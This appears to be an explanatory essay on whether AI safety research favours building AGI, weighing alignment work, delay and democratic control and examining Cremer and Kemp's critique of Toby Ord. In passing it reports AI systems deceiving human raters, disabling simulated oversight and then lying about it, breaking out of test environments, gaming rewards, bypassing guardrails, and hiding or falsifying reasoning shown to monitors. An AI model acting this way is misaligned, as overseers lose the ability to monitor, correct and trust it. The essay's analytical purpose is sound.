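# Does AI safety research favour building AGI? Aligned development, delay and democratic control

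## The risk, the research and the three policy options

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of the field deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Some of its researchers think AGI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control over its own future, and much of their work goes into making AGI safe for when somebody builds it. An outsider might instead expect people with that opinion to say that nobody should build AGI, that nobody should build it yet, or that the public should decide. Cremer and Kemp (2021) raised this objection in *Democratising Risk*, and suspected that the usual advice to make AGI safe came from either a belief that the technology is coming regardless or an unspoken wish to have it.

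### The terms

Writers on AI roughly agree on what AGI is but disagree on where it starts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a measurable threshold, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives AI systems the test batteries that psychologists use on people and combines the results into a score, where 100% means AGI. The definition includes versatility because AI progress has been uneven. In late 2025, AI systems were far ahead of educated adults on some tasks but less versatile overall. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

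Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Many researchers care about AGI mainly as the step before it, because an AI that can do the work of AI researchers can help build its own successor, which can then do the same. This loop is called recursive self-improvement once it runs without people. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in June 2026 that AI systems are approaching it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, Anthropic also disclosed that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase.

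Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues note that alignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These intentions do not always agree, so an AI system could do exactly what its developer wants and still be disastrous for everyone else.

An existential risk, narrowly defined, is a risk of human extinction. Wider definitions, such as those used by the philosophers Toby Ord (in *The Precipice*) and Nick Bostrom, also include the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Journalists have also confused the definitions, repeatedly reporting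 Ord's 1 in 6 estimate for existential catastrophe as a 1 in 6 chance of extinction. The distinction matters to anyone who proposes never to build AGI, because the proposal removes a risk under the narrow definition but may itself be an existential risk under Bostrom's.

### Why some researchers fear a catastrophe

The fear arises because developers train AI models on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict the result. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, developers may reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, people gave feedback on an AI system's answers, and the system got better at convincing them it was right without being right more often. Second, the model may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the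 same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. People notice and correct such mistakes in a weak system, but a system more capable than its overseers could conceal them or resist being switched off, because correction would interfere with the goal it has learned. If it also had access to computing infrastructure, money or critical services, people might be unable to regain control.

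Each step in that chain is open to dispute. Such a loss of control would require an AI system that is able to undermine oversight, tends to do so, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Some experts think that the necessary capabilities will never come, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think extinction is plausible. The laboratory evidence up to early 2026 was suggestive but rather easy to discount. For instance, models had switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it, but the researchers had told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", which partly explains the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues judged in February that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low for a loss of control.

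By September, according to an industry insider quoted in Fortune (2026), models from several developers had broken out of secure test environments and into the systems of real companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Such break-ins are far from a permanent loss of control, but they weaken the claim that models misbehave only when researchers set them up to do so.

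People could also lose control of AI more slowly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), drawing on an earlier edition of the international report, distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems work around human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing so. Passive loss of control can happen without any misaligned goal, so success in alignment research would not by itself prevent it.

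### Three options and the questions they answer

Anyone who takes the danger seriously has at least three things to recommend.

One option is research aimed at making AGI aligned when it comes. The research agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, is mostly engineering and measurement. Its chapter on developing trustworthy systems covers specification (defining what the system is for), design and implementation, and verification (checking that the system works as specified). Another part covers how to assess risks, including loss of control, and the secure facilities that evaluators need for testing dangerous models.

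Another option is to delay AGI or stop it. A pause would temporarily stop the development of AI above some level of capability. A halt would have no fixed end, and governments or companies would lift it only if stated conditions were met. The third option is democratic control, in which the people affected by AI make decisions about its development through procedures that give them an equal say, such as citizens' assemblies.

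The three options answer different questions, although people often discuss them as rivals. Alignment research is about how to build AGI, delaying and stopping are about whether and when to build it, and democratic control is about who decides. Democratic control leaves the other questions open until those people decide. Four short positions show how the answers can combine.

| Position | Whether to build AGI | When | How | Who decides |
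|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build soon with safety work | Yes | As soon as the safety work permits | Alignment research alongside development | Usually the developers, within the law |
| Build after a long delay | Yes | After decades, or once set conditions hold | Alignment research during the delay | Whoever can enforce the delay, probably governments |
| Never build | No | Never | Alignment research only as insurance, in case somebody builds it anyway | Whoever can enforce a permanent ban |
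| Let the public choose | As the public decides | As the public decides | As the public decides | The public |

Alignment research has a place in the first three rows, and a public vote could add it to the fourth. We can therefore infer little about which of these positions someone holds from the fact that they work on alignment. A person can also, without contradiction, fund alignment research, support a ten-year pause to give the research time to succeed, and want a referendum before the pause ends.

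Letting the public choose is also less cautious than it may sound, because voters might choose to build AGI next year. Someone who supports a vote only because they expect a "no" believes that AGI should never exist, or should not exist yet, and would have to say what they think if the vote went the other way.

Real positions don't fit the table's rows exactly. The closest to the first row is probably that of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but in the same passage they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence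 than surrender humanity's control of its future by building it, so they too accept "never", but only conditionally. They also concede that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If that is right, knowing exactly how to align superintelligence would not settle whether to build it.

The questions are logically separate, but their answers depend on one another. Anyone who thinks AGI should wait until alignment is solved makes its date depend on the research. And because a system can only be aligned with somebody's intentions, the question of "who" remains even after the engineers have finished. In practice, a government that hears only from people who work on how to build AGI may never ask whether it should exist. Cremer and Kemp want the field to consider whose proposals are heard and who chooses among them. It is fair to ask this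 even of advisers whose own views are consistent.

### Wanting AGI and expecting it

To say that safety researchers have a "pro-technology stance" can mean any of three things:

- They want AGI eventually. A good future has AGI in it at some point, and a long wait would be acceptable.
- They want AGI soon. It should come within years or a couple of decades, and every year of delay is a cost.
- They expect AGI. It will arrive, whatever they would prefer.

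Anyone who wants AGI soon also wants it eventually, but people can expect AGI without wanting it at all, and may even dread it. A person can also want AGI eventually and still campaign against every laboratory now trying to build it.

One way to tell the three groups apart is to imagine how they would respond if a reliable, worldwide stop to AGI development, without drawbacks, became available tomorrow. People who expect AGI and dread it would accept immediately, since they had held back from recommending a stop only because they thought it could not work. People who want AGI eventually might accept a stop for fifty years, and people who want it soon would refuse. No such stop is available, so nobody can run this test, and all three groups might sign the same research agenda.

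The difference between expecting AGI and wanting it soon also affects what counts as evidence. The insider in Fortune said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, although researchers have no reliable way to align the systems. Fear of a competitor is consistent with merely expecting AGI, since a company that thinks someone will build it may prefer to build it itself. Commercial pressure is harder to classify, because a firm that stands to profit from AGI has a reason to want it soon, whatever its staff feel. Cremer and Kemp offered two explanations for the field's advice. One is a belief that AGI is inevitable, which is a form of expecting it. The other is an implicit wish for the technology, which is a form of wanting it, though they leave open how soon.

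### Late 2026

These distinctions now matter in practice at the companies that build the strongest models. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic, usually the more publicly cautious company, said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The report also described "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release but used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

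The fullest account of the disagreement among staff is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. They are not superintelligent, because they have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, but an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

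Mills gives two technical reasons for the trouble. First, much of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. More capable models get better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. Second, developers used to have models write out their reasoning step by step so that a monitor could catch dangerous plans, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a false account of it for the monitor.

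The staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, some would stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and others say the companies should stop training new models altogether. Only the last proposal is about whether to build. Internal use changes who gets to run a model that already exists. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The companies' executives currently make these decisions, and researchers and employees told Mills they fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

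The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many employees hold each view, so the report is good evidence that the split exists but poor evidence of its size. Leaders of both companies have also publicly called for limits on AI development. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had proposed limits across the industry. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit". *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei also delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security around it. Training is now due to begin in January.

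## The charge that safety research favours building AGI

Cremer and Kemp's objection takes up only a few sentences of a long paper whose main argument is that the study of existential risk lacks a sound method. In a section on definitions, they cite the advice on AI in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), probably the best-known book in the field, as an example of a researcher's values determining which remedies he recommends. They kept the passage when they republished the paper as a book chapter in 2024.

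### The argument in five steps

With the steps numbered, their reasoning goes like this:

1. Ord considers AI the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years.
2. He grants that slowing, delaying or halting AI development could help avoid the risk.
3. He nevertheless recommends research into aligned AGI, and not moratoria, citizen surveys or transparency measures.
4. The best explanation is either technological determinism, the belief that technologies arrive on a course that political choice can hardly alter, or an implicit advocacy of advanced technology.
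5. Either way, his advice supports a dangerous course, the development of advanced AI, which the people who bear the risk did not choose.

Readers can check steps 1 to 3 against the book they describe. Step 4 is a guess about motives, based on what Ord left out. Cremer and Kemp word it more cautiously than the summary above, saying that his recommendation "seems to assume" one thing or the other. They also say the advocacy would be for "instrumental purposes", presumably meaning that someone might favour AGI for what it would help humanity achieve, such as curing diseases or settling space, rather than for its own sake.

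Cremer and Kemp do not share Ord's ranking of the dangers. His estimate relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, which they consider a doubtful guide to existential risk, and they call the account of how AI would cause extinction far from complete. This is slightly at odds with step 5, where they describe developing advanced AI as particularly risky. Their argument works best as a conditional claim that anyone who believes what Ord believes about AI should at least consider not building it. Readers who think his estimate is absurd will find no separate case for stopping AGI in Cremer and Kemp's paper.

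### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp think that both explanations in step 4 echo a broader outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach. The study of existential risk grew out of it, largely through Nick Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s, and they consider it by far the most influential outlook in the field. It has three pillars:

- Transhumanism is the view that there is value in ways of living beyond present human biology, such as far longer lives, enhanced minds or digital existence.
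- Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Adding happy people makes the world better, whoever they are and whenever they live.
- Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever we expect to have the best effect on the long-run future.

The pillars reinforce one another. If transhumanists are right, future lives could be much better than ours, and a total utilitarian adds up the value of all of them. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity never leaves Earth, which is more than a million for each person alive today. Because the total value could be so large, a strong longtermist can put protecting that future above nearly everything we could do for people now.

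AI is the greatest threat to the future that techno-utopians hope for, but it is also one of the main ways of reaching it, since superintelligence is among the things transhumanists want. Someone who only wanted to keep people alive could treat AGI as a hazard with some ordinary benefits, but a techno-utopian who gave it up permanently would lose much of the future they were trying to protect.

Cremer and Kemp call the approach an ideal type, meaning that writers hold its elements to different degrees, much as countries are capitalist to different degrees. This is a reasonable way to describe a movement, but it makes the charge against any one person harder to test. Bostrom's commitment to all three pillars would not show that Ord's advice on AI came from those pillars, and Cremer and Kemp call Ord's version more moderate.

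They also object that the approach hides values in its definitions. Bostrom says openly that he thinks humanity should reach technological maturity, meaning close to the maximum possible economic productivity and control over nature. Ord defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, but does not specify what that potential is. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and then discuss its potential patiently and collectively, a process he calls the Long Reflection.

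Cremer and Kemp think this plan is circular. Nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what that potential is, so whoever protects it during the first stage already needs the answer that the Long Reflection is supposed to produce. They think Ord fills the gap with techno-utopian values. His last chapter dwells on expansion into space, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, without explaining why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They prefer Bostrom on this point because he makes his values visible, which lets readers reject them.

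The definition hardly affects the advice on AI as long as the danger is extinction, since Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different values have reason to prevent it. It begins to matter when someone proposes giving up AGI, because then we have to count the good that AGI might have done, and how much that good matters depends on what humanity's potential is. Even so, Ord's definition does not rule out a halt. He lists three ways of losing our potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which we never recover, and a permanent dystopia. A civilisation that kept everything except AGI would not obviously fit any of these.

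### What Ord recommends

Ord does rank AI as the greatest existential risk. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, a reader's commentary on the policy advice in Appendix F of his book, reports these estimates.

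He also doesn't recommend a stop, partly because preventing the development of a risky technology may be too difficult, whereas we may be able to reduce the danger by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. So he can accept, as Cremer and Kemp report he does, that halting AI would help avoid the risk, and still doubt that anyone can halt it.

Appendix F has four recommendations on unaligned AI:

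- Foster international collaboration on safety and risk management.
- Explore options for governing advanced AI.
- Do technical research on aligning advanced AI with human values.
- Do technical research on other parts of AGI safety, for instance secure containment and tripwires, which are mechanisms that catch a system doing something it should not.

Only half of Ord's recommendations on AI are for technical research. Cremer and Kemp write that he supports research into aligned AGI "instead of delaying, stopping or democratically controlling" AI, but the first two items on his list are international collaboration and governance. They are correct that he recommends no moratorium, no survey of citizens and no transparency measure for AI, though he does recommend transparency about accidents in high-security biology laboratories.

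The governance items are also much vaguer than the research items. A minister who read the list would learn what kind of research to fund, but on governance would learn only that someone should "explore options", which could include a moratorium or a voluntary code of conduct. Ord mentions international collaboration and governance separately, but doesn't propose a treaty, an inspectorate or any other international body for AI.

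The list is also short. Ord makes seven recommendations on nuclear war and eight on climate change, though he considers each about a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. The same commentary notes gaps in the AI list and suggests additions: work on what human values are, more theoretical research on the foundations of AI agents, and closer study of the arguments for AI risk. All of these are research, and none is about slowing down. These are one reader's quick notes from April 2020, so they cannot tell us much about the field, but they fit the pattern Cremer and Kemp complained about.

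### The advice to the British government

Cremer and Kemp say that a report for British policymakers echoed Ord's recommendations. That report, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), set out what the UK government could do about extreme risks within twelve months. Because Ord was a lead author, any similarity adds little evidence about the field. It is better evidence of Ord's own views and of what he and his colleagues thought a government could use.

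The chapter on AI makes five recommendations, and alignment research is not among them. Under them, the government would track progress in AI, bring technical experts into the civil service and Parliament, keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons, stress-test its computer and AI systems throughout their lives, and bring its definition of lethal autonomous weapons into line with other countries'. The nuclear weapons proposal would ban one use of AI outright, and Britain would press other countries to adopt the same ban.

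Alignment research appears in a separate chapter on research funding. There the authors recommend more money for four kinds of technical work:

- Alignment: training AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.
- Robustness: making sure they still behave well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.
- Interpretability: understanding how they work inside.
- Assurance: finding ways to be confident that a system is safe before it does anything important.

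They also propose spending about £35 million a year on free or subsidised computing power for safety research and socially beneficial uses of AI. The three priced items in the AI chapter total £2.3 million a year. The report's proposed spending therefore heavily favours research, as Cremer and Kemp said. But the computing power would also let outsiders audit commercial and government AI systems, which is a kind of transparency measure. It would also help build open alternatives to commercial models, which is AI development.

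| Measure | Ord's appendix (2020) | Ord and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Two of the four items | More funding, and computing power |
| Domestic governance | "Explore options" | Progress tracking, experts in government, stress tests |
| International action | Collaboration on safety | A norm against AI in nuclear command |
| Transparency | None for AI | Computing power for audits |
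| Citizen surveys | None | None |
| A moratorium on AGI | None | None |

Ord and colleagues are fairly open about wanting advanced AI. They expect human-level AI to be "highly beneficial to humanity in countless ways" if it shares human objectives, and they tell ministers that safety research will make Britain more competitive. One of the three contributors to the AI chapter worked at OpenAI. But they were trying to persuade a government that wanted Britain to be a "science and tech superpower", so they would probably have mentioned competitiveness whatever their private hopes. They come closest to urging restraint in a passage on biology, where they call for more caution about experiments that make viruses deadlier and say that dangerous AI research deserves similar caution.

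The paper could have called for Britain to campaign for limits on AGI, so Britain's inability to stop AGI by itself in 2021 does not excuse the missing moratorium. The paper recommended that Britain campaign to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, even though Britain could not have kept it out of other countries' systems by itself.

### Why leave out a moratorium?

Ord recommended some governance measures alongside safety research, but none that would delay or stop AGI. Cremer and Kemp attribute this omission to either a belief that AGI is inevitable or a desire to see it built.

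Cremer and Kemp distinguish several kinds of determinism. On the simplest view, technology advances almost by itself. On a subtler view, economic and military competition select for powerful technologies, so somebody will almost certainly build anything that gives a large strategic advantage. On a third view, stopping a technology is possible, but trying would be a poor use of effort. Cremer and Kemp say the result is the same in each case, because nobody treats stopping as a serious option.

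These beliefs have the same results at any given moment, but events can change some more easily than others. People who think a moratorium is a poor use of effort can change their minds when public opinion shifts or when the heads of AI companies themselves ask for limits, while a strict determinist has no reason to. Judging by his remark that prevention "may be too difficult", Ord belongs to the third group. The remark is a hedged judgement about difficulty, and whether it was a good one in 2020 depends on the historical evidence about stopping technologies.

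As evidence that the field wants AGI, Cremer and Kemp say in a footnote that it is often willing to stop dangerous research in biology. This argument is weaker against Ord than against the field in general, because he did not call for a ban on the most dangerous biological experiments either.

His book does show that he wants an advanced technological future. In the opening chapter of *The Precipice*, he writes that we know of no fundamental obstacle to settling other stars, and that our descendants could take whatever we value, from beauty and freedom to discovery and art, much further than we can. He also thinks anyone who expects progress to fail now has the burden of explaining why. He acknowledges technology's harms, noting that the centuries after the invention of farming brought more work, worse food and more disease, and he dates humanity's present danger from the first atomic bomb.

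Ord, however, sees no need to hurry. Entire galaxies move beyond our reach every year because the universe is expanding, but he estimates that we lose only about one part in five billion of our potential each year, too little to call for "a grand strategy of haste". At that rate, waiting a hundred years would lose one fifty-millionth of our potential. If the wait lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, it would save about fifty thousand times as much as it lost.

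This calculation leaves out a lot, including the benefits of AGI that people now alive would miss and the chance that something else might go wrong during the century. Still, on Ord's own numbers, a long delay looks very worthwhile if anyone could arrange one. The calculation counts against the suspicion that he wanted AGI quickly, but it also makes his silence about delay more puzzling. The only reason he gives for that silence is that delay would be difficult.

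Ord may also have wanted a list of things that officials could act on at once. He may have expected a call for a moratorium to provoke AI researchers and make cooperation harder, or thought that it would lose the book readers in government. Each of these reasons is partly a judgement about what was feasible, so Cremer and Kemp could classify them under the third kind of determinism, but none requires Ord to have secretly wanted AGI. With so many possible causes, one author's omission is weak evidence for any of them. The same omission across a whole field would be stronger evidence, because personal and tactical reasons should vary between writers, but showing that would require evidence from many writers, not just one book and one report by Ord.

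### Speeding up and slowing down

Some of the sharpest replies to Cremer and Kemp's paper came on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Cremer announced it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the research on existential risk. One commenter thought the paper described the techno-utopian approach accurately but said it left out how supporters of that approach would reply, particularly their case for differential technological development. This is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones come first.

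The strategy of differential technological development, which is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, explains much of why someone who fears AGI would still recommend research on it. Even if every important technology will eventually arrive, people may be able to influence the order. *Differential technological development*, a forum post, therefore treats the strategy as compatible with plausible forms of technological determinism. Aligned AI is a common example of a protective technology that the strategy would put first.

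Cremer and Kemp discuss the strategy twice, so it is too strong to say that they ignored it. They raise two difficulties. Scholars would have to know years or decades ahead which technologies that don't yet exist will be dangerous. They would also have to speed up some technologies and slow down others worldwide, even though the technologies depend on one another. Cremer and Kemp do not see why this should be easier than a simple ban.

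The commenter is right, however, that they don't give the obvious answer. A donor can speed up protective research alone by paying for it, whereas a ban on AGI works only if nearly everyone capable of building it obeys. That makes research the clear choice for someone with a few million dollars and no way to enforce a ban, and it is a good defence of funding alignment research.

Differential technological development is a weaker defence of leaving out everything else, because the strategy calls for slowing dangerous technology as well as speeding up protective technology. Slowing a dangerous technology takes much the same cooperation as banning it, and a ban can be one way to slow it. Someone who recommends the strategy but only ever argues for speeding up protective technology still has to explain why they leave out the other half. The strategy is also harder to apply to AI because the protective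 and dangerous technologies may be nearly the same, since research that makes a system do what its developers want can also make it more useful.

Other commenters read the paper as an argument for degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of the economy. Someone objected that it never mentions economic growth. The commenter who had raised differential technological development answered by quoting Cremer and Kemp, including their question of why anyone who cares most about freedom or equality should be horrified by a future without industry. That commenter found such a future abhorrent and pointed to a child and infant mortality rate of 48.6%. The reply was that Cremer and Kemp meant stopping particular technologies, such as AGI, which is not necessarily connected to growth. Many jurisdictions ban their governments from using facial recognition to protect civil liberties, and nobody calls that degrowth.

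The reply is correct about the AGI argument. All five steps could be true in a society that doubled its income every generation, built rockets and wiped out malaria. But the commenters had some basis for the broader reading, because Cremer and Kemp complain elsewhere that the field dismisses "regressing, relinquishing, or stopping" many technologies. Cremer and Kemp would have had an easier time with their critics if they had separated the case against building one dangerous technology from their doubts about technological civilisation.

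### A risk that other people bear

The last step in the argument is that developing AGI is dangerous and that the people in danger did not choose it. Cremer and Kemp call the danger created by a measure meant to reduce another danger "response risk". In their view, building aligned AGI to protect against unaligned AGI carries a great deal of response risk, since the attempt might fail and everyone would suffer the consequences.

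Cremer and Kemp argue that the people giving this advice are unlike the people it affects. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be fewer still. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors pay for much of it. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million in grants related to potential risks from AI.

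Cremer wrote on the forum that, before they published the paper, senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising central figures could cost people their funding, and that some had tried to prevent publication. More than 20 reviewers had read drafts, and the published version was the 28th. The authors had picked about half the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. Several grantmakers replied that the paper would not count against its authors, and one offered to fund more criticism like it. Cremer named none of the scholars and said she didn't know whether the fears were justified. Fear of losing grants can still narrow what researchers propose, even if donors would not object.

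This supports Cremer and Kemp's demand that the field ask who makes recommendations and who chooses among them, but it isn't an objection to alignment research in particular. If Ord had recommended a worldwide moratorium, the same small group would have been advising everyone else to do without AGI, and nobody would have voted for that either. Consent matters more for building than for waiting, because a later generation could lift a moratorium but not reverse an extinction. However, this is an argument from caution, and it would hold even if the advisers were perfectly representative.

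### Two harsher versions

Cremer and Kemp allow that safety researchers may be acting in good faith. They say they agree with some parts of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism, and they call the advocacy they suspect "implicit", so researchers might not notice it in themselves. Others have made harsher accusations against the field.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, describes the concern for safety as a strategy. She calls effective altruism a Trojan horse for transhumanism, and says its leaders practise inoculation, the communication scholars' term for admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. On her account, transhumanists in the late 1990s had a bad reputation as extreme libertarians and uncritical enthusiasts for technology. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the others that they would win more support by focusing on making new technologies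 safe and fairly distributed. Some then presented transhumanist technologies as ways of saving lives. Others warned that the same technologies could destroy humanity, but still argued for building them.

Gleiberman's history is strongest on what the founders wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, records that he cited the enormous good such a system could do. In its early appeals, which Gleiberman quotes, the institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. The founders were openly advocating superintelligence, though their successors became known for warning against it.

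But someone who set out to build superintelligence, studied the problem and sincerely became frightened would also have written enthusiastic early documents and cautious later ones. Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known advocates of stopping AGI development altogether, which is hard to explain as a way of protecting the project from criticism. Hughes's advice shows that one transhumanist saw political advantages in talking about safety, but Gleiberman would need evidence about later researchers to show that they were following that advice.

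In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a wider family of overlapping ideologies supplies much of the motive for building AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace this family to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps AI developers avoid responsibility for what their systems already do, such as harming marginalised groups and concentrating power. Gebru and Torres would rather direct attention to present harms, whereas Cremer and Kemp criticise how the field studies extinction but want the study to continue.

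Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on ideology. Engineers test a product by specifying what it is for and the conditions it has to work under, then checking whether it works. A bridge, for example, has a specified maximum load. AGI is supposed to do almost anything, almost anywhere, so there is no specification to test it against, and they conclude that nobody can properly establish that it is safe. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

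The 2025 definition of AGI partly addresses this, because its test scores show when a system counts as AGI. But it doesn't specify what the system is for or what it must never do, and a safety test needs both. Alignment researchers might reply that they are looking for a different kind of assurance, about what a system is trying to do, which would also apply to tasks nobody listed, but they have not yet found it. If Gebru and Torres are right that they can't, then nobody can follow the advice to "make AGI safe", even if the person giving it doesn't want AGI.

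## Does studying how to make a technology safe mean recommending it?

Cremer and Kemp inferred from Ord's advice that he either believes AGI is inevitable or quietly advocates it. That inference works only if advice about making a technology safe carries some message about whether the technology should exist. "Implicit advocacy" could refer to any of four claims about that message:

1. **Endorsement.** Advice to align AGI makes sense only if AGI should exist.
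2. **Expectation.** Advice to align AGI makes sense only if AGI will exist, or at least might.
3. **Silence.** Someone who gives advice about AGI without mentioning a stop has considered stopping and rejected it.
4. **Choice.** Someone who works on aligning AGI, and could have worked on stopping it, prefers that AGI be built.

We can check endorsement and expectation by logic alone. Silence and choice are claims about people, so whether they hold depends on the circumstances.

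### Endorsement

The endorsement claim fails because safety advice is usually conditional. "If anyone builds AGI, they should align it" can be true even if nobody should build AGI, just as "if you drive home drunk, drive slowly" can be true even if you should take a taxi. Imagine three people who rank the possible outcomes differently:

- An opponent of AGI thinks no AGI is best, aligned AGI is second best and unaligned AGI is worst.
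- A cautious supporter thinks aligned AGI is best, no AGI is second best and unaligned AGI is worst.
- An enthusiast thinks aligned AGI is best, unaligned AGI is second best and no AGI is worst.

All three accept the conditional advice because they prefer aligned AGI to unaligned AGI. We can't tell from their giving this advice where they rank a world without AGI.

The argument that anyone who recommends alignment recommends AGI, because aligned AGI is still AGI, has the same flaw as the reasoning in the gentle murder paradox, which James Forrester published in 1984. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. In simple logics of obligation, anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it logically requires. Murdering Jones gently requires murdering him, so once Smith is going to murder Jones, the logic implies that he ought to. Logicians took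 this as a reason to repair the logic.

Some advice, such as "We should build aligned AGI", is unconditional and explicitly advocates building AGI. The philosopher Simon Friederich is careful to give conditional advice in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, where he asks what democracies should do if they decide to allow AGI. He argues that AGI that always did what its operators wanted would be catastrophic because of the power it would give them. In the months after writing the article, he came to think that AGI development may have to slow radically for the transition to go well.

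### Expectation

The expectation claim is true in its weaker version, that AGI might exist, because alignment research would be pointless if AGI were impossible. The research doesn't depend on the stronger version, that AGI will exist. For example, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives the reasoning that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. If a treaty halved the chance that anyone ever builds the dangerous systems, the same research would save about half as many lives in expectation, still over four million. So the research can be worth doing even for someone who thinks that AGI may never be built.

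Critics have a stronger case against advisers who start by saying AGI might be built and go on to assume it will be. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that a speculative assumption about AGI becomes a given and constrains every other policy choice, instead of being treated as one outcome that policy could change. This fairly describes a plan that starts with a date for AGI and considers only what we can do by then, but not everyone who assigns AGI a probability, since a probability can depend on what governments do.

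### Silence

We often learn something from what people leave out. If a doctor lists treatments for a bad knee and doesn't mention surgery, the patient will conclude that the doctor doesn't recommend it. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, we draw such inferences because we assume that speakers give as much information as the conversation needs. But the inference works only if the speaker was supposed to cover all the options, knew about the missing one and had no other reason to leave it out. A patient who asks a physiotherapist for exercises can't conclude anything about surgery from the answer.

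By this standard, if a paper on interpretability doesn't mention a moratorium, we can't infer its authors' views on one, because nobody reads such a paper for a complete AI policy. In his book, by contrast, Ord was advising on what humanity should do about its greatest risks, and he knew that stopping was an option. It is reasonable to conclude that he decided against recommending a moratorium.

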